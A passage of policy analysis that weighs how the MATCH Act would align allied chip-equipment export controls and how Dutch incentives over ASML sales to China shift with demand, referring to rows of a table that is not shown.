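The MATCH Act fits the second and fourth rows best, because it would prevent a Dutch or Japanese firm from profiting by American restraint and would apply to all the suppliers at about the same time. It does little for the first row and probably makes the sixth worse.

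Which row describes the Netherlands depends partly on demand for ASML's machines. While other customers are waiting for them, a wider ban costs the Dutch economy fairly little, and the government is likely to object mainly over who has authority and the risk of retaliation. Washington could then gain more by letting The Hague write the rule and promising help if China retaliates than by offering ASML money. If the AI boom ends and machines stand unsold, the first row applies. A Dutch government that had complied because of a threat might then keep the rule on paper but have strong reasons to grant exceptions.
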